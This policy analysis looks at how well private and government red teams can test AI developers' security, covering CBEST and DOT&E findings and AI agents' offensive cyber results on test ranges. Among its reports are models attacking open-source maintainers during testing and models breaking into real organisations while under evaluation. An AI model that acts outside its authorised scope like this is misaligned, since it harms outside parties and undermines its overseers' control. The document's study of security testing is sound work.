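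DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* reports 45 assessments of operational networks, systems and missions in fiscal 2021, for which the office provided resources including red teams and intelligence support. In fiscal 2022 DOT&E wrote that persistent gaps in resources and personnel, a problem it had raised in fiscal 2015, still limited the department's ability to test against teams portraying state adversaries. The rules, which it had also raised as a problem in fiscal 2015, had eased somewhat. According to the following year's review, many commands were making their exercises more realistic, and the office could imitate more advanced adversaries in some of them. That increased the demand for skilled attackers, and DOT&E asked for more red-team resources to meet it.

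In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. Its newest annual review, *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), came out in March 2026, signed by Carroll Quade, an official performing the director's duties. In the introduction, Quade writes of resetting priorities, eliminating duplicated work and making more use of data from contractors' own tests. The programme that runs the cyber assessments survived, and DOT&E describes it as still working with Cyber Command. In the same review, DOT&E's *T&E Resources* calls for investment in recruiting, training and keeping skilled staff, including for cyberspace operations.

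None of this shows whether the cuts changed the number or quality of red-team attacks. The operators mostly belong to the armed services and other agencies, so shrinking DOT&E doesn't directly reduce their number. But the office has helped pay for the teams, arranged for them to borrow advanced tools, and pushed reluctant commanders to loosen the rules. It has also been the main public source of evidence that the teams were falling short. If that work suffers, government red teams could get weaker while outsiders hear less about it.

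Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies test AI developers. Those agencies' teams might have better tools and more experience of real espionage than the military red teams that DOT&E reviewed, so DOT&E's criticisms don't automatically apply to them. A developer that accepts a government test would still need to know which team is coming, how long it will stay, and whether anyone has authorised it to use the capabilities that make a government test worth having. A good private firm might well do better than a tired service red team with public tools and only two weeks for the test.

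### What a failed attack is worth

A red team less capable than a state attacker can harm its client by giving it false confidence. The inputs used here to show the size of this problem are illustrative, not estimates of any real team or company.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI developers, 100 could resist a determined state and 900 could not. Each hires a red team to try to reach its model weights. The team fails 95 percent of the time against a developer that could resist a state. It occasionally succeeds, perhaps because the client gave it a foothold that a state would have struggled to obtain. A mediocre team also fails half the time against a developer that could not resist a state, because it lacks the time, tools or skill to find the route that a state would use.

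The mediocre team then fails to break into 95 of the 100 strong developers and 450 of the 900 weak ones. Of the 545 developers that pass, only 95, or about 17 percent, could resist a state. Passing the test therefore raises the probability that a developer is secure from 10 percent to about 17 percent, much less than most executives would infer from a clean report.

A better team fails against only 10 percent of the weak developers. That leaves 95 strong and 90 weak developers with clean reports, so the chance that any one of them is secure rises to about 51 percent. But clients learn almost nothing from a team so restricted that it fails against 90 percent of weak developers.

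| How often the team fails against a developer that could not resist a state | Developers with a clean report, out of 1,000 | Share of those that could resist a state |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 905 | about 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 545 | about 17 percent |
| 10 percent | 185 | about 51 percent |

When an attack succeeds, the team's skill matters much less. If the mediocre team gets in, the chance that the developer could resist a state falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If the better team gets in, it falls to about 0.6 percent. A client can therefore learn a lot from a modest team that succeeds. Eligible Receiver was worth running even with public tools for the same reason. Once the team broke in, the military knew it had a problem, without needing to know how the NSA's best operators would have fared.

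Repeating the test helps less than it seems to, because the same people with the same tools will tend to miss the same things. If the mediocre team failed twice and the failures were independent, the chance that the developer is secure would rise to about 29 percent. In the worst case, the second failure adds no information. Pacific Command's years of exercises, for example, did not amount to one thorough search. The money would be better spent on a second team with different methods, or on more time and better tools for the same team.

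All of this depends on how often the team fails to break into a target that a state could breach, and buyers rarely know this rate. A developer could estimate it roughly by building a copy of part of its network, leaving several known routes open, and counting how many the team finds. The count would probably overstate the team's ability, since the developer can only plant weaknesses it already understands. The military's practice ranges could serve a similar purpose.

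## AI models as tools for private red teams

In fiscal 2015, a Pentagon red team got into a well-defended network only after two developers of advanced tools joined it. AI models can now do some of what those developers did, and firms that attack AI companies under contract have begun to get models with fewer restrictions. How much closer this brings a private team to an intelligence agency's abilities depends on which parts of a state's attack a model can carry out.

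### How a model attacks a network

A language model only produces text, so an attack needs a second program, called a scaffold, that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model then uses the results to choose the next command. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others. The supervisor keeps a list of tasks and hands them to helper models, which can probe several machines at once. A separate step checks whether each reported flaw is real. ARTEMIS also summarises its progress at intervals and resumes from the summary, which lets it work for many hours.

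To chain weaknesses, a model has to track what each discovery makes possible, such as a password on one machine that opens another. To find a zero-day, a flaw nobody knows about, it has to guess how software might fail, test the guess and revise it. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own.

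noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The lower score is the better guide for anyone testing an AI developer, because a careful company will already have patched the older flaws. Recent flaws are also less likely to have been in the model's training data.

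### The UK's hardest test range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps a series of simulated networks for models to attack. One of the earlier networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a planted 32-step attack route that AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. AISI reported that a later version of that model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, with nobody defending either network.

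AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. SpecterOps, which attacks OpenAI's systems under contract, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for corporate work, system management, and research and development. The machines run automated protection, and the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research zone and gave them no other guidance.

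| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its ranges before.

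If the model's success rate on this network were below about 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so the result is much weaker evidence about other networks.

Some of the conditions also favoured the attacker. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so the test was close to an assumed breach, although the models had no passwords. AISI had turned off a Windows credential-protection feature because it worked badly on the simulated machines. The network had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold inside it.

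Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network, because no security staff were watching. Other evidence suggests that models have improved less at stealth than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* puts GPT-6 Astra at 52 percent on evasion and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 51 percent, yet on Zero Energy GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

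Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's result. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's accidental head start may have affected its result.

For a private red team, the low cost is almost as useful as the success rate. A developer could build a copy of part of its network and let a model attack it dozens of times without risking the real one. SpecterOps already sells custom ranges for testing models, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The copy would lack whatever its builders forgot to include, so human testers would still have to attack the real network.

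### Ten professionals and an AI on a live network

Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with ten security professionals on a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and an account with a student's permissions, and could do up to ten hours of active work over four days. The researchers scored every valid flaw on how much skill it took to find and exploit and how much harm it could cause. They ran ARTEMIS, one of the AI agents, for 16 hours but counted only its first ten hours.

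The best professional scored 111.4. The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine professionals, and 9 of its 11 reports were valid. The other version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh, and just over half of its reports were valid.

Lin and colleagues report that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour, so in 2025 the saving came with a large drop in quality. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, although the task and network were different.

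People and models also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it handled the system's graphical interface badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because its web page would not load in a modern browser. The professionals' findings also differed from each other, and most of the 49 flaws were each found by only one or two people. A firm that uses a model alongside its staff therefore gets some of the benefit of a second team with different methods.

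The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once. It could usually carry out the attack but often failed to notice the opportunity. A former state operator who knows where to look could be most useful in spotting those opportunities, which makes experience more valuable to a firm with a capable model.

The study was closer to a penetration test than to a red-team exercise. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so nobody had to avoid detection. Ten people are also too few for a reliable ranking. The study's models date from 2025, so its scores are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

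### Two ranges with opposite results

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested models against active defenders, which Zero Energy lacked. The researchers instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five state-linked hacking groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean), using public descriptions of each group's habits. They ran 20 contests, ten on a simulated company network and ten on a simulated military one. In each, an AI defender had 30 minutes to strengthen the network before the attacker arrived, and the whole session lasted about six hours.

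The attacker won all ten contests on the company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines each time. In eight of them, it used the defender's own management software to control the machines. It never won on the military network, where the defender either contained it or reached a stalemate.

These outcomes did not change with the group the attacker imitated or the model that defended, so the most likely cause is the layout of the networks. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an attacker facing no defender needed about 4 hours to take over a company range and about 48 hours to take over a military range that joined two organisations. An attacker with five and a half hours therefore had more than enough time on the first kind of network but far too little on the second.

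Time may not be the whole explanation. Balassone and colleagues report that attackers on the military network ran out of promising routes well before the session ended and kept repeating the same scans. They conclude that longer sessions would have changed nothing. If a network has only a few routes, a defender with a head start can close a large share of them, which would explain both the long solo attack and the stalemates. But the two networks differed in many ways, so the experiment can't show which feature stopped the attacker.

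The same model won every contest on one network and none on the other. Buyers therefore have a reason to distrust general claims about what an AI attacker can do. The difference is also encouraging for AI developers, since they can choose how to arrange their networks.

In the successful runs, between 55 and 80 percent of the attacker's techniques matched the public profile of the group it was imitating. A public profile contains only what investigators have caught a group doing, so a model that follows it reproduces known habits without the group's secret exploits or existing access. Balassone and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that individuals can now operate like a state's hackers. Several of the researchers have an interest in that stronger claim because they work for Alias Robotics, which supplied the attack software and one of the defending models. Such a model is still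 useful to a private red team because it makes imitating a particular adversary much cheaper.

### What the NSA did with Mythos

In the summer of 2026, a claim spread online that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, had broken into the NSA. Kiteworks' *When AI Becomes the Red Team* traces the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Rudd told Senator Mark Warner that the model had gotten through "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner repeated the remark in the Senate while arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, and the journalist Shashank Joshi then quoted it in *The Economist*.

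According to Kiteworks, the NSA placed Mythos inside a replica of its classified environment for an authorised red-team exercise, with other security tools in use and engineers present. Joshi later accepted that the quotation needed more context.

Neither account suggests a hostile break-in, but they differ on the target. Rudd's words, as Warner relayed them, refer to the classified systems themselves, while Kiteworks, which sells data-protection products, describes a replica. A replica is plausible because it would let the NSA try the model without endangering live intelligence work. But Kiteworks relies on security professionals and press reports for that claim and cites no statement from the agency. The safest description is an authorised test, probably on a replica, in which Mythos was one of several tools.

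The exercise is a poor measure of the model's ability because Kiteworks does not say how many systems were involved, whether anyone was defending them, or how much of the work the engineers and other tools did. It is better evidence of where the NSA gets its tools, because the agency was using a commercial model that Anthropic had also given to about 150 vetted institutions by June. Some private testers could therefore work with the same model as the NSA, but the agency can combine it with secret exploits and access that private testers don't have.

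### Who gets the less restricted models

Ordinary models often refuse to help with an attack, even when the target has consented. In tests by Lin and colleagues, two of the systems refused outright. OpenAI's Daybreak programme reduces such refusals for organisations it has vetted, and its more permissive tier, Daybreak Red, covers penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* describes an internal OpenAI test in which a specialised model completed 95 percent of advanced cybersecurity requests, while standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent. The standard model probably scored lower mostly because it refused requests, not because it lacked the skill to complete them.

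According to OpenAI, only approved businesses and other organisations can normally get Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply for the more limited Daybreak Blue, which is meant for defensive work. Buying other OpenAI services doesn't guarantee approval for either tier. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a process in which an applicant fills in a form, an outside company verifies the business, and OpenAI decides whether it is suitable. The published steps do not include a government security clearance.

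Approved organisations must use a single managed sign-in for their staff. The less restricted behaviour is off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within researchers' limits. The model needs separate approval, and by default its API accepts connections only from approved network addresses.

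Ordinary Daybreak approval covers only an organisation's own security work and expressly excludes security services it sells to others. A testing firm therefore needs to join OpenAI's separate partner programme. Partners can build the models into a product or use them in a managed service, and OpenAI expects monitoring and human review in both cases.

TrustedSec, a testing firm founded by former NSA and Marine Corps hacker David Kennedy, joined in October 2026. It plans to use Daybreak Red "where approved", with its own consultants in charge and only with the client's authorisation. SpecterOps (2026) announced in November that it would bring Daybreak Red's capabilities to its corporate clients. Neither announcement includes results from a client's network, so it is too early to say how much the models improve these teams.

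If SpecterOps used an OpenAI model to test one of OpenAI's competitors, details of the competitor's weaknesses could pass through OpenAI's servers. Daybreak does not exempt customers from data retention by default, although they can arrange an exemption separately. A developer that hires a private firm to keep its secrets from the government should find out which models the testers will use and who can read what the testers type.

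Permission from OpenAI doesn't ensure that a model will stay within the client's limits either. In May, models that Irregular was testing broke into real organisations, and Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to attack the maintainers of open-source software during testing. Lin and colleagues had someone watch every AI session, with three independent ways to stop it. No agent left the permitted targets. A private team could do this too, but the supervision would use up some of the labour that the model saves.

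### What a model can't supply

AI models narrow the gap between private red teams and government agencies most in exploits and labour, two of the five parts of an agency's capability. A firm that can find new flaws with models depends less on buying them or borrowing them from a government. It can also try far more attack routes than its staff could check by hand.

AI models could save a great deal on labour. An OC4 operation takes about 100 person-years, or roughly 200,000 working hours. At $11 an hour, that much model time would cost about $2.2 million, less than a quarter of RAND's upper budget for such an operation. But 200,000 hours of one model are not equivalent to a hundred people from several professions. Copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so later hours of testing will probably reveal much less than the first.

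A model can't give a private team an insider whom a foreign service recruited years ago, a server tampered with on its way to the data centre, or an implant that has been in a supplier's network since before the contract began. It might write a convincing approach to an employee, but it can't reproduce a relationship a case officer has built over several years.

A client can give a red team a head start, such as access to a researcher's laptop or a compromised supplier account. An AI model makes these head starts more valuable because it can cheaply run a separate test from each of many starting points. The developer could then compare how dangerous each kind of access would be if a spy had it.

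### Attackers get the same tools

States don't need approval from Daybreak because they can build their own models, run openly available ones without safeguards, or steal better ones. Balassone and colleagues cite Google's threat researchers, who linked a Russian military group and other attackers to at least five families of malware that use language models. The researchers also documented the first case of attackers using a zero-day exploit that an AI had developed.

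AI could hurt states more than private teams in some ways. A secret exploit keeps its value only until someone else finds the flaw, which an older RAND estimate said took a median of five years. If companies use models to search their own software, they may find many of these flaws much sooner, and an agency's stockpile of exploits would lose some of its advantage. But states can also use models to replace exploits faster.

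The hypothetical group of 1,000 AI developers in the previous section shows how a team can improve without giving its clients much more assurance. Only 100 of them could resist a determined state, and a mediocre team failed to break into half of the rest, so 17 percent of those with a clean report were secure. If AI tools cut that failure rate to 20 percent, the share rises to about 35 percent. But if the same tools also let states break into half of the 100 previously secure developers, the share falls back to 20 percent, even assuming the team's failure rate against the newly vulnerable developers is also 20 percent.

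Clean reports also go out of date faster. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt to break into the Zero Energy network, and a company with that network might have been reassured. By November, a newer model was breaking in on every attempt, at a median cost of $168.

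## CBEST: private teams testing banks under state rules

British financial regulators have used private red teams since 2014 to test whether the country's most important banks could withstand a sophisticated attacker. Their scheme, CBEST, is the longest trial of the arrangement that AI developers are now considering, in which the authorities set the rules and the bank hires attackers from commercial firms. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority run CBEST together.

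CBEST was a response to a gap in ordinary testing. In ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*, Ian Glover, president of CREST, a membership body for security-testing firms, said existing penetration tests gave good assurance against traditional attacks but did not cover more sophisticated attacks on critical assets. According to Private Banker International, the authorities wanted a "direct readout" of whether a bank could withstand the attacks most likely to harm financial stability. CBEST's documents call the attack phase penetration testing, but the testers imitate particular attackers and hide from the defenders. This makes it a threat-led test, meaning a red-team exercise based on intelligence about the attackers most likely to target the client.

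### How a test runs

A test usually starts when the regulator sends the bank a letter, and the bank then has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. A bank can also ask for a test, and the regulator may request one after an incident. The Bank of England's current guide, the 2024 edition of *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, divides the work into four phases.

| Phase | Usual length | What happens | What the regulator does |
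|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 6 weeks | The bank sets up a control group, agrees the scope and hires an intelligence firm and a testing firm | Names the business services to test and agrees the scope |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | The intelligence firm profiles likely attackers and writes scenarios | Comments on the scenarios at a workshop |
| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | The testing firm attacks live systems | Gets updates, usually weekly, and agrees any help for the testers |
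| Closure | 4 weeks | The bank plans its repairs | Reviews the plan, then follows the repairs for 6 to 12 months or longer |

These phases add up to 34 weeks, but the average test takes 9 to 12 months.

The regulator decides which services to test, choosing those whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The bank proposes the systems that support each service, and the two agree on what the testers should try to do to them, such as read data, alter it or interrupt the service. The bank can argue about individual systems, but it can't exclude its most important service from the test.

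The intelligence firm then studies the bank as an attacker would, mostly without touching its systems, so that the defenders don't notice. The bank gives the firm an overview of those systems because a real attacker might spend months collecting the same information. The firm bases its scenarios on recorded attacks and sets goals for the testers in each one. If the firm finds a serious vulnerability, it must tell the bank at once. The bank may fix the vulnerability, and the testers can later act as if it were still there.

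The testers attack the systems that serve real customers unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to. Fourteen weeks is long for a commercial test but well short of the year that RAND allows for an OC4 operation. To make up part of the difference, the guide allows a "leg up", in which the bank helps testers who are progressing slowly past an obstacle, provided the regulator agrees and the final report mentions it. The testers also say what they think they could have achieved with more time and resources.

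The test may exclude some attacks, including physical break-ins and floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. For a destructive attack, the testers can proceed until they could do the damage, then stop. The parties must always discuss scenarios involving disloyal employees and compromised suppliers. To simulate an insider, the bank can give the testers a real user's profile and a working device.

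### Who controls the test and who sees the results

The control group is a small number of senior people at the bank, and they should be the only staff who know about the test. They approve the plans and can temporarily halt the test at any time if they fear it will damage a system or disrupt a service. The bank should hold this power because it would have to deal with the damage, but an embarrassed bank could also misuse it.

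The rules make such misuse harder. The regulator must approve every change to the control group's membership. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has warned its defenders, excluded weak systems or pressed for a more favorable report. The bank must report to CREST any testers who manipulate the process. Testers who want the bank's business again still have a reason to stay quiet, so the duty to report probably catches blatant cheating better than subtle pressure.

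The regulator receives the intelligence reports, the test plan, the findings and the repair plan. Before sharing reports, the bank removes personal information and technical details such as internet addresses, system names and configurations. The regulator can therefore learn, for example, that the testers reached the payment system with a password from a shared file, without learning which server held the file. A similar arrangement would ease AI developers' fear that an agency might keep what it learns about their networks. The protection is incomplete because the regulator also attends meetings, can ask for every draft, and has the bank agree not to redact reports unnecessarily.

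The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, has only a small role in each test. The regulator checks that the bank has registered for the NCSC's free warning service, which draws on some intelligence feeds unavailable elsewhere. The NCSC also contributes to the regulators' periodic review of results across the sector. The guide gives it no role in attacking the bank or choosing who does, so banks get some benefit from the agency's intelligence without letting its operators into their networks.

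### Who may attack a bank

A testing firm needs accreditation from the Bank of England and must belong to CREST and follow its codes of conduct. It must also employ people who have passed two CREST examinations. The Certified Simulated Attack Manager examination covers penetration testing, project management and control of risk to live systems. The Certified Simulated Attack Specialist examination covers attack techniques. Intelligence firms need staff with a separate qualification, and certified people must sign off all major work.

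Experience requirements are harder to confirm. According to Pen Test Partners' *CBEST Red Teaming*, a testing firm's page about its own service, the manager and the specialist on each test must each have 14,000 hours of penetration testing experience and 4,000 hours at financial institutions. The page doesn't make clear whether the 4,000 hours count toward the 14,000. At 1,750 working hours a year, 14,000 hours is eight years. The Bank of England's guide names the examinations but sets no number of hours, although a separate document for providers may do so.

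The guide also gives no count of accredited firms and refers readers to CREST's register. RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks* put the number at 16 in 2025. It also reports that regulators require a test every three years, whereas the guide mentions only a supervisory cycle and a list that the regulators regularly agree on.

The guide doesn't require certified staff to have served in an intelligence agency or to hold a security clearance. If the stated hours are right, a former GCHQ officer who spent ten years breaking into foreign networks could still have too little time attacking banks to qualify to lead a test. The scheme selects people who can attack a payment system without stopping payments. Like the US military's certification of its red teams, it gives more assurance that testers are competent and work safely than that they can match a particular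 state. An examination can't establish loyalty, which is a matter for personnel vetting.

CREST is in an awkward position because it represents the testing industry while also examining testers and handling complaints about them. The regulators answer that they reviewed its accreditation process and codes, and added their own requirements for the financial sector. CREST's *CBEST* lists "comprehensive, enforceable and meaningful codes of conduct" among the benefits, but a list of penalties CREST had imposed would be better evidence.

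Accredited private firms also test British government departments, under a sister scheme to CBEST called GBEST. CREST records that bidders needed CBEST experience during the pilots but not for the wider roll-out. In autumn 2026 the NCSC launched its Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme, in which private providers test critical organisations. According to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme Standards* (2026), the scheme sets standards for companies, technical work, reports and individual competence, and is intended for clients including government bodies and operators of essential services.

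The UK government has therefore chosen contractors for at least some tests of nationally important networks, even though it has GCHQ. This is decent evidence that officials find private teams useful, but weaker evidence that they consider them equal to GCHQ, because the government would also have to use contractors if GCHQ had too few operators.

### What thirteen tests found in 2025

The regulators publish an anonymised review of the results. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial infrastructure. The attackers testers imitated most often included highly capable state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The review reports 469 "successful tactics", or about 36 per test. These are steps in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving to another machine, so a single break-in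 can include many of them.

Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. Testers found unpatched and badly configured systems, weak passwords, and passwords stored in spreadsheets and open file shares. Administrator accounts had more permissions than they needed. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Monitoring missed early signs of attack, and some networks did not properly separate development systems from the ones that serve customers.

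These faults closely resemble those DOT&E listed for US military networks in fiscal 2015. Earlier CBEST reviews also stressed basic security, according to the foreword of the 2024 guide. But the published figures can't show whether banks are improving. The regulators first analysed attack techniques this way in 2025, and the review doesn't report failed attempts or how many teams reached their final goals.

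A competent private team can find basic weaknesses, such as passwords kept in a spreadsheet, and a bank should fix these before paying for more sophisticated testing. Fixing them also helps against state attackers. The NCSC's contribution to the review describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US authorities link to China, relied on valid credentials and on tools already present in its victims' networks.

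The findings are much less informative about a bank that has fixed these problems. Testers generally take the easiest route that works, and a team that has found an administrator's password has no reason to use up a zero-day, so the tests can miss weaknesses that are harder to exploit. The review describes zero-days and custom malware as tools of highly capable attackers but doesn't say whether any tester used them. The results support hiring private teams first, but they don't show that such teams are enough for a developer aiming at SL5.

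The review also suggests that basic faults persist because banks often repair the hole that testers used without fixing its cause, such as an incomplete inventory of their machines. The regulators want banks to check that repairs work and measure how much they reduce risk, instead of counting completed tasks. More skilled testers wouldn't solve this problem, because the banks already know about the faults.

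### Europe's rules on internal and external testers

The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks created a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, in 2018. *Threat intelligence providers*, part of the scheme's guidance, describes tests of live production systems, people and processes, using scenarios based on threat intelligence, as in CBEST. CBEST has a central list of accredited testing firms, but under TIBER-EU the client must check that a provider meets the requirements unless an accreditation body does so.

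National authorities could choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has made threat-led tests compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select, normally at least once every three years. The Act lets many of these firms use their own employees as attackers if the authority approves and the employees have enough resources and no conflict of interest. Such a firm must still hire external testers for every third test and always get its threat intelligence from an outside provider. Large banks directly supervised by the European Central Bank may use only external testers, and CBEST likewise requires an independent company for every test.

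The EU's compromise makes some sense. Employees know the network, which saves weeks of exploration, and they can attack it all year. But they share the assumptions of the colleagues who built it and depend on the same managers for promotion. An AI developer with a good internal red team could use it for most tests and regularly bring in outsiders to look for problems it has stopped noticing.

### Cost, safety and a small pool of testers

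The most basic criticism of CBEST is that it checks a bank at one moment. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* reports the view that such tests are valuable but limited, and should supplement automated checks and continuous internal testing. The regulators seem to agree, since they also ask banks for continuous monitoring. But automated checks only look for faults that someone has thought to include, whereas a red team can find new ways to chain faults together, so a sensible bank would use both.

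The tests are also expensive. The guide gives no price, but a bank has to pay two outside firms, commit senior staff for most of a year and then fix the weaknesses found. The regulators limit the burden by reserving CBEST for the most important institutions. If they ran 13 tests a year and tested each institution every three years, the scheme would cover about 40 institutions.

Other institutions can use STAR-FS, which the regulators introduced in 2024. Under the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide*, the institution manages its own test and sends the regulator a summary and a repair plan. A test that the institution started itself can count for supervision only if the regulator knew about it and had a chance to comment on the scope. The institution may also add caveats to reports it disagrees with. This gives the institution more control, but the regulator has less opportunity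 to notice if the scope omits a weak system.

A test on live systems could stop payments, so the rules require a risk plan, named contacts and experienced testers. Each precaution makes the test a little less like a real attack, and excluding physical entry leaves out a method that states use. The argument for still testing live systems is that only they have the forgotten accounts and careless staff habits that testers exploit. A bank can also test the excluded attacks separately.

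Regulated tests may understate the pace of an attacker who lets an AI model run unsupervised, as the UK's AI Security Institute did on its Zero Energy range. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a CREST survey of 26 providers of threat-led tests, 81 percent of which used AI beyond experiments. But of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomous testing, none let AI do it. Waiting for a human to approve each action can slow an attack and so distort what the bank learns about how fast its defenders are.

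The survey also found that 92 percent of respondents thought a provider needs the client's explicit approval before giving client information to an outside AI service. CREST now offers firms an optional accreditation for AI-enabled testing (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). The first ten firms joined in September (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*).

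If RegTech Analyst's count is right, 16 firms shared 13 tests in 2025, less than one test each, so the shortage is probably of experienced individuals rather than companies. Testers in such a small pool also tend to work in similar ways, since the same examinations shape everyone's training. The regulators strongly encourage banks to change providers between tests and now question those that don't. Changing providers helps if the new testers think differently, but it also reveals the bank's weaknesses to another company.

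### What would carry over to AI developers

An AI developer could copy much of CBEST by contract. It could hire separate firms to gather threat intelligence and carry out the attack, keep the test secret from its defenders, record any help given to the attackers, and remove technical details before showing the results to outsiders. But a contract can't give it a supervisor. Banks accept CBEST from authorities that already oversee them and can follow their repairs for a year. No authority has equivalent power over AI developers, so a developer that disliked its results could hire a less demanding firm next time.

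STAR-FS is the closer model for now because the institution runs the test itself. A developer could publicly commit to regular tests and let an outside body comment on the scope and see the repair plan. This commitment would be weaker than supervision but harder to abandon quietly than a private contract.

Threat intelligence would be a problem even if AI developers had a supervisor. CBEST bases its scenarios on observed attacks and concentrates on what is probable rather than theoretically possible. That suits banks, which criminals and states have attacked for decades. There is little public evidence of how a state would steal model weights, so a commercial intelligence firm would have to rely on attacks on other industries or guess. A government agency could improve the scenarios by describing, even vaguely, the methods it expects, without sending anyone into the developer's network.

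The small number of leading AI developers causes two further difficulties. An anonymous review of 13 financial institutions conceals their identities fairly well, but competitors could probably recognise one another in a review of five AI developers. Testers would also gain experience slowly. A tester who works full time on a 14-week attack gains 560 hours, so would need about seven tests to reach 4,000. If five developers each had one test every three years, that would take more than four years even for someone who took part in every test. Hardly anyone would qualify, because the work would be split among testers at several firms. A body that accredited testers for AI developers would do better to watch them attack a realistic practice network than to count their hours.

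A test every three years would also be far too slow when models improve as quickly as they did on Zero Energy. During a single CBEST test, which takes 9 to 12 months, the attackers' abilities could change more than the bank's network. CBEST lets the intelligence firm update its scenarios during the attack, and a developer would need such updates constantly.

The biggest difference is that the theft of model weights can't be undone, whereas a bank can often reverse a false payment or restore damaged records from a backup. The testers should therefore never remove the real weights, since a copy on their machines would be a new target for thieves. The developer could instead put a meaningless file of the same size behind the same protections and ask them to take that. They would still have to move terabytes past the monitoring systems, which is the step defenders have the best chance of noticing.

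The same difference affects repairs. Regulators may follow a bank's repairs for a year because a weakness in one service can be tolerable while other controls limit the losses. If testers find a working route to a developer's model weights, someone else may already have used it to steal them. The developer should close the route or take the weights offline within hours, then search its logs for earlier intrusions.

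## What a security clearance allows a private tester to do

Under CBEST, testers can attack Britain's most important banks without holding a security clearance. An American AI developer can likewise hire people without clearances to attack its own network, because the client gives permission to break in, as far as it has the power to do so. A clearance means that a government trusts someone with classified information, but US rules leave very little room for a cleared tester to use an agency's secret methods on a private job.

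### Personal clearances, facility clearances and need-to-know

Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (online as the eCFR) contains the rules for American companies. A personal clearance is an official finding that someone is eligible for access to classified information up to a certain level. The eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* bases the three levels on the harm that officials could expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Information about intelligence sources and methods, which probably includes an agency's hacking techniques, can require further approval.

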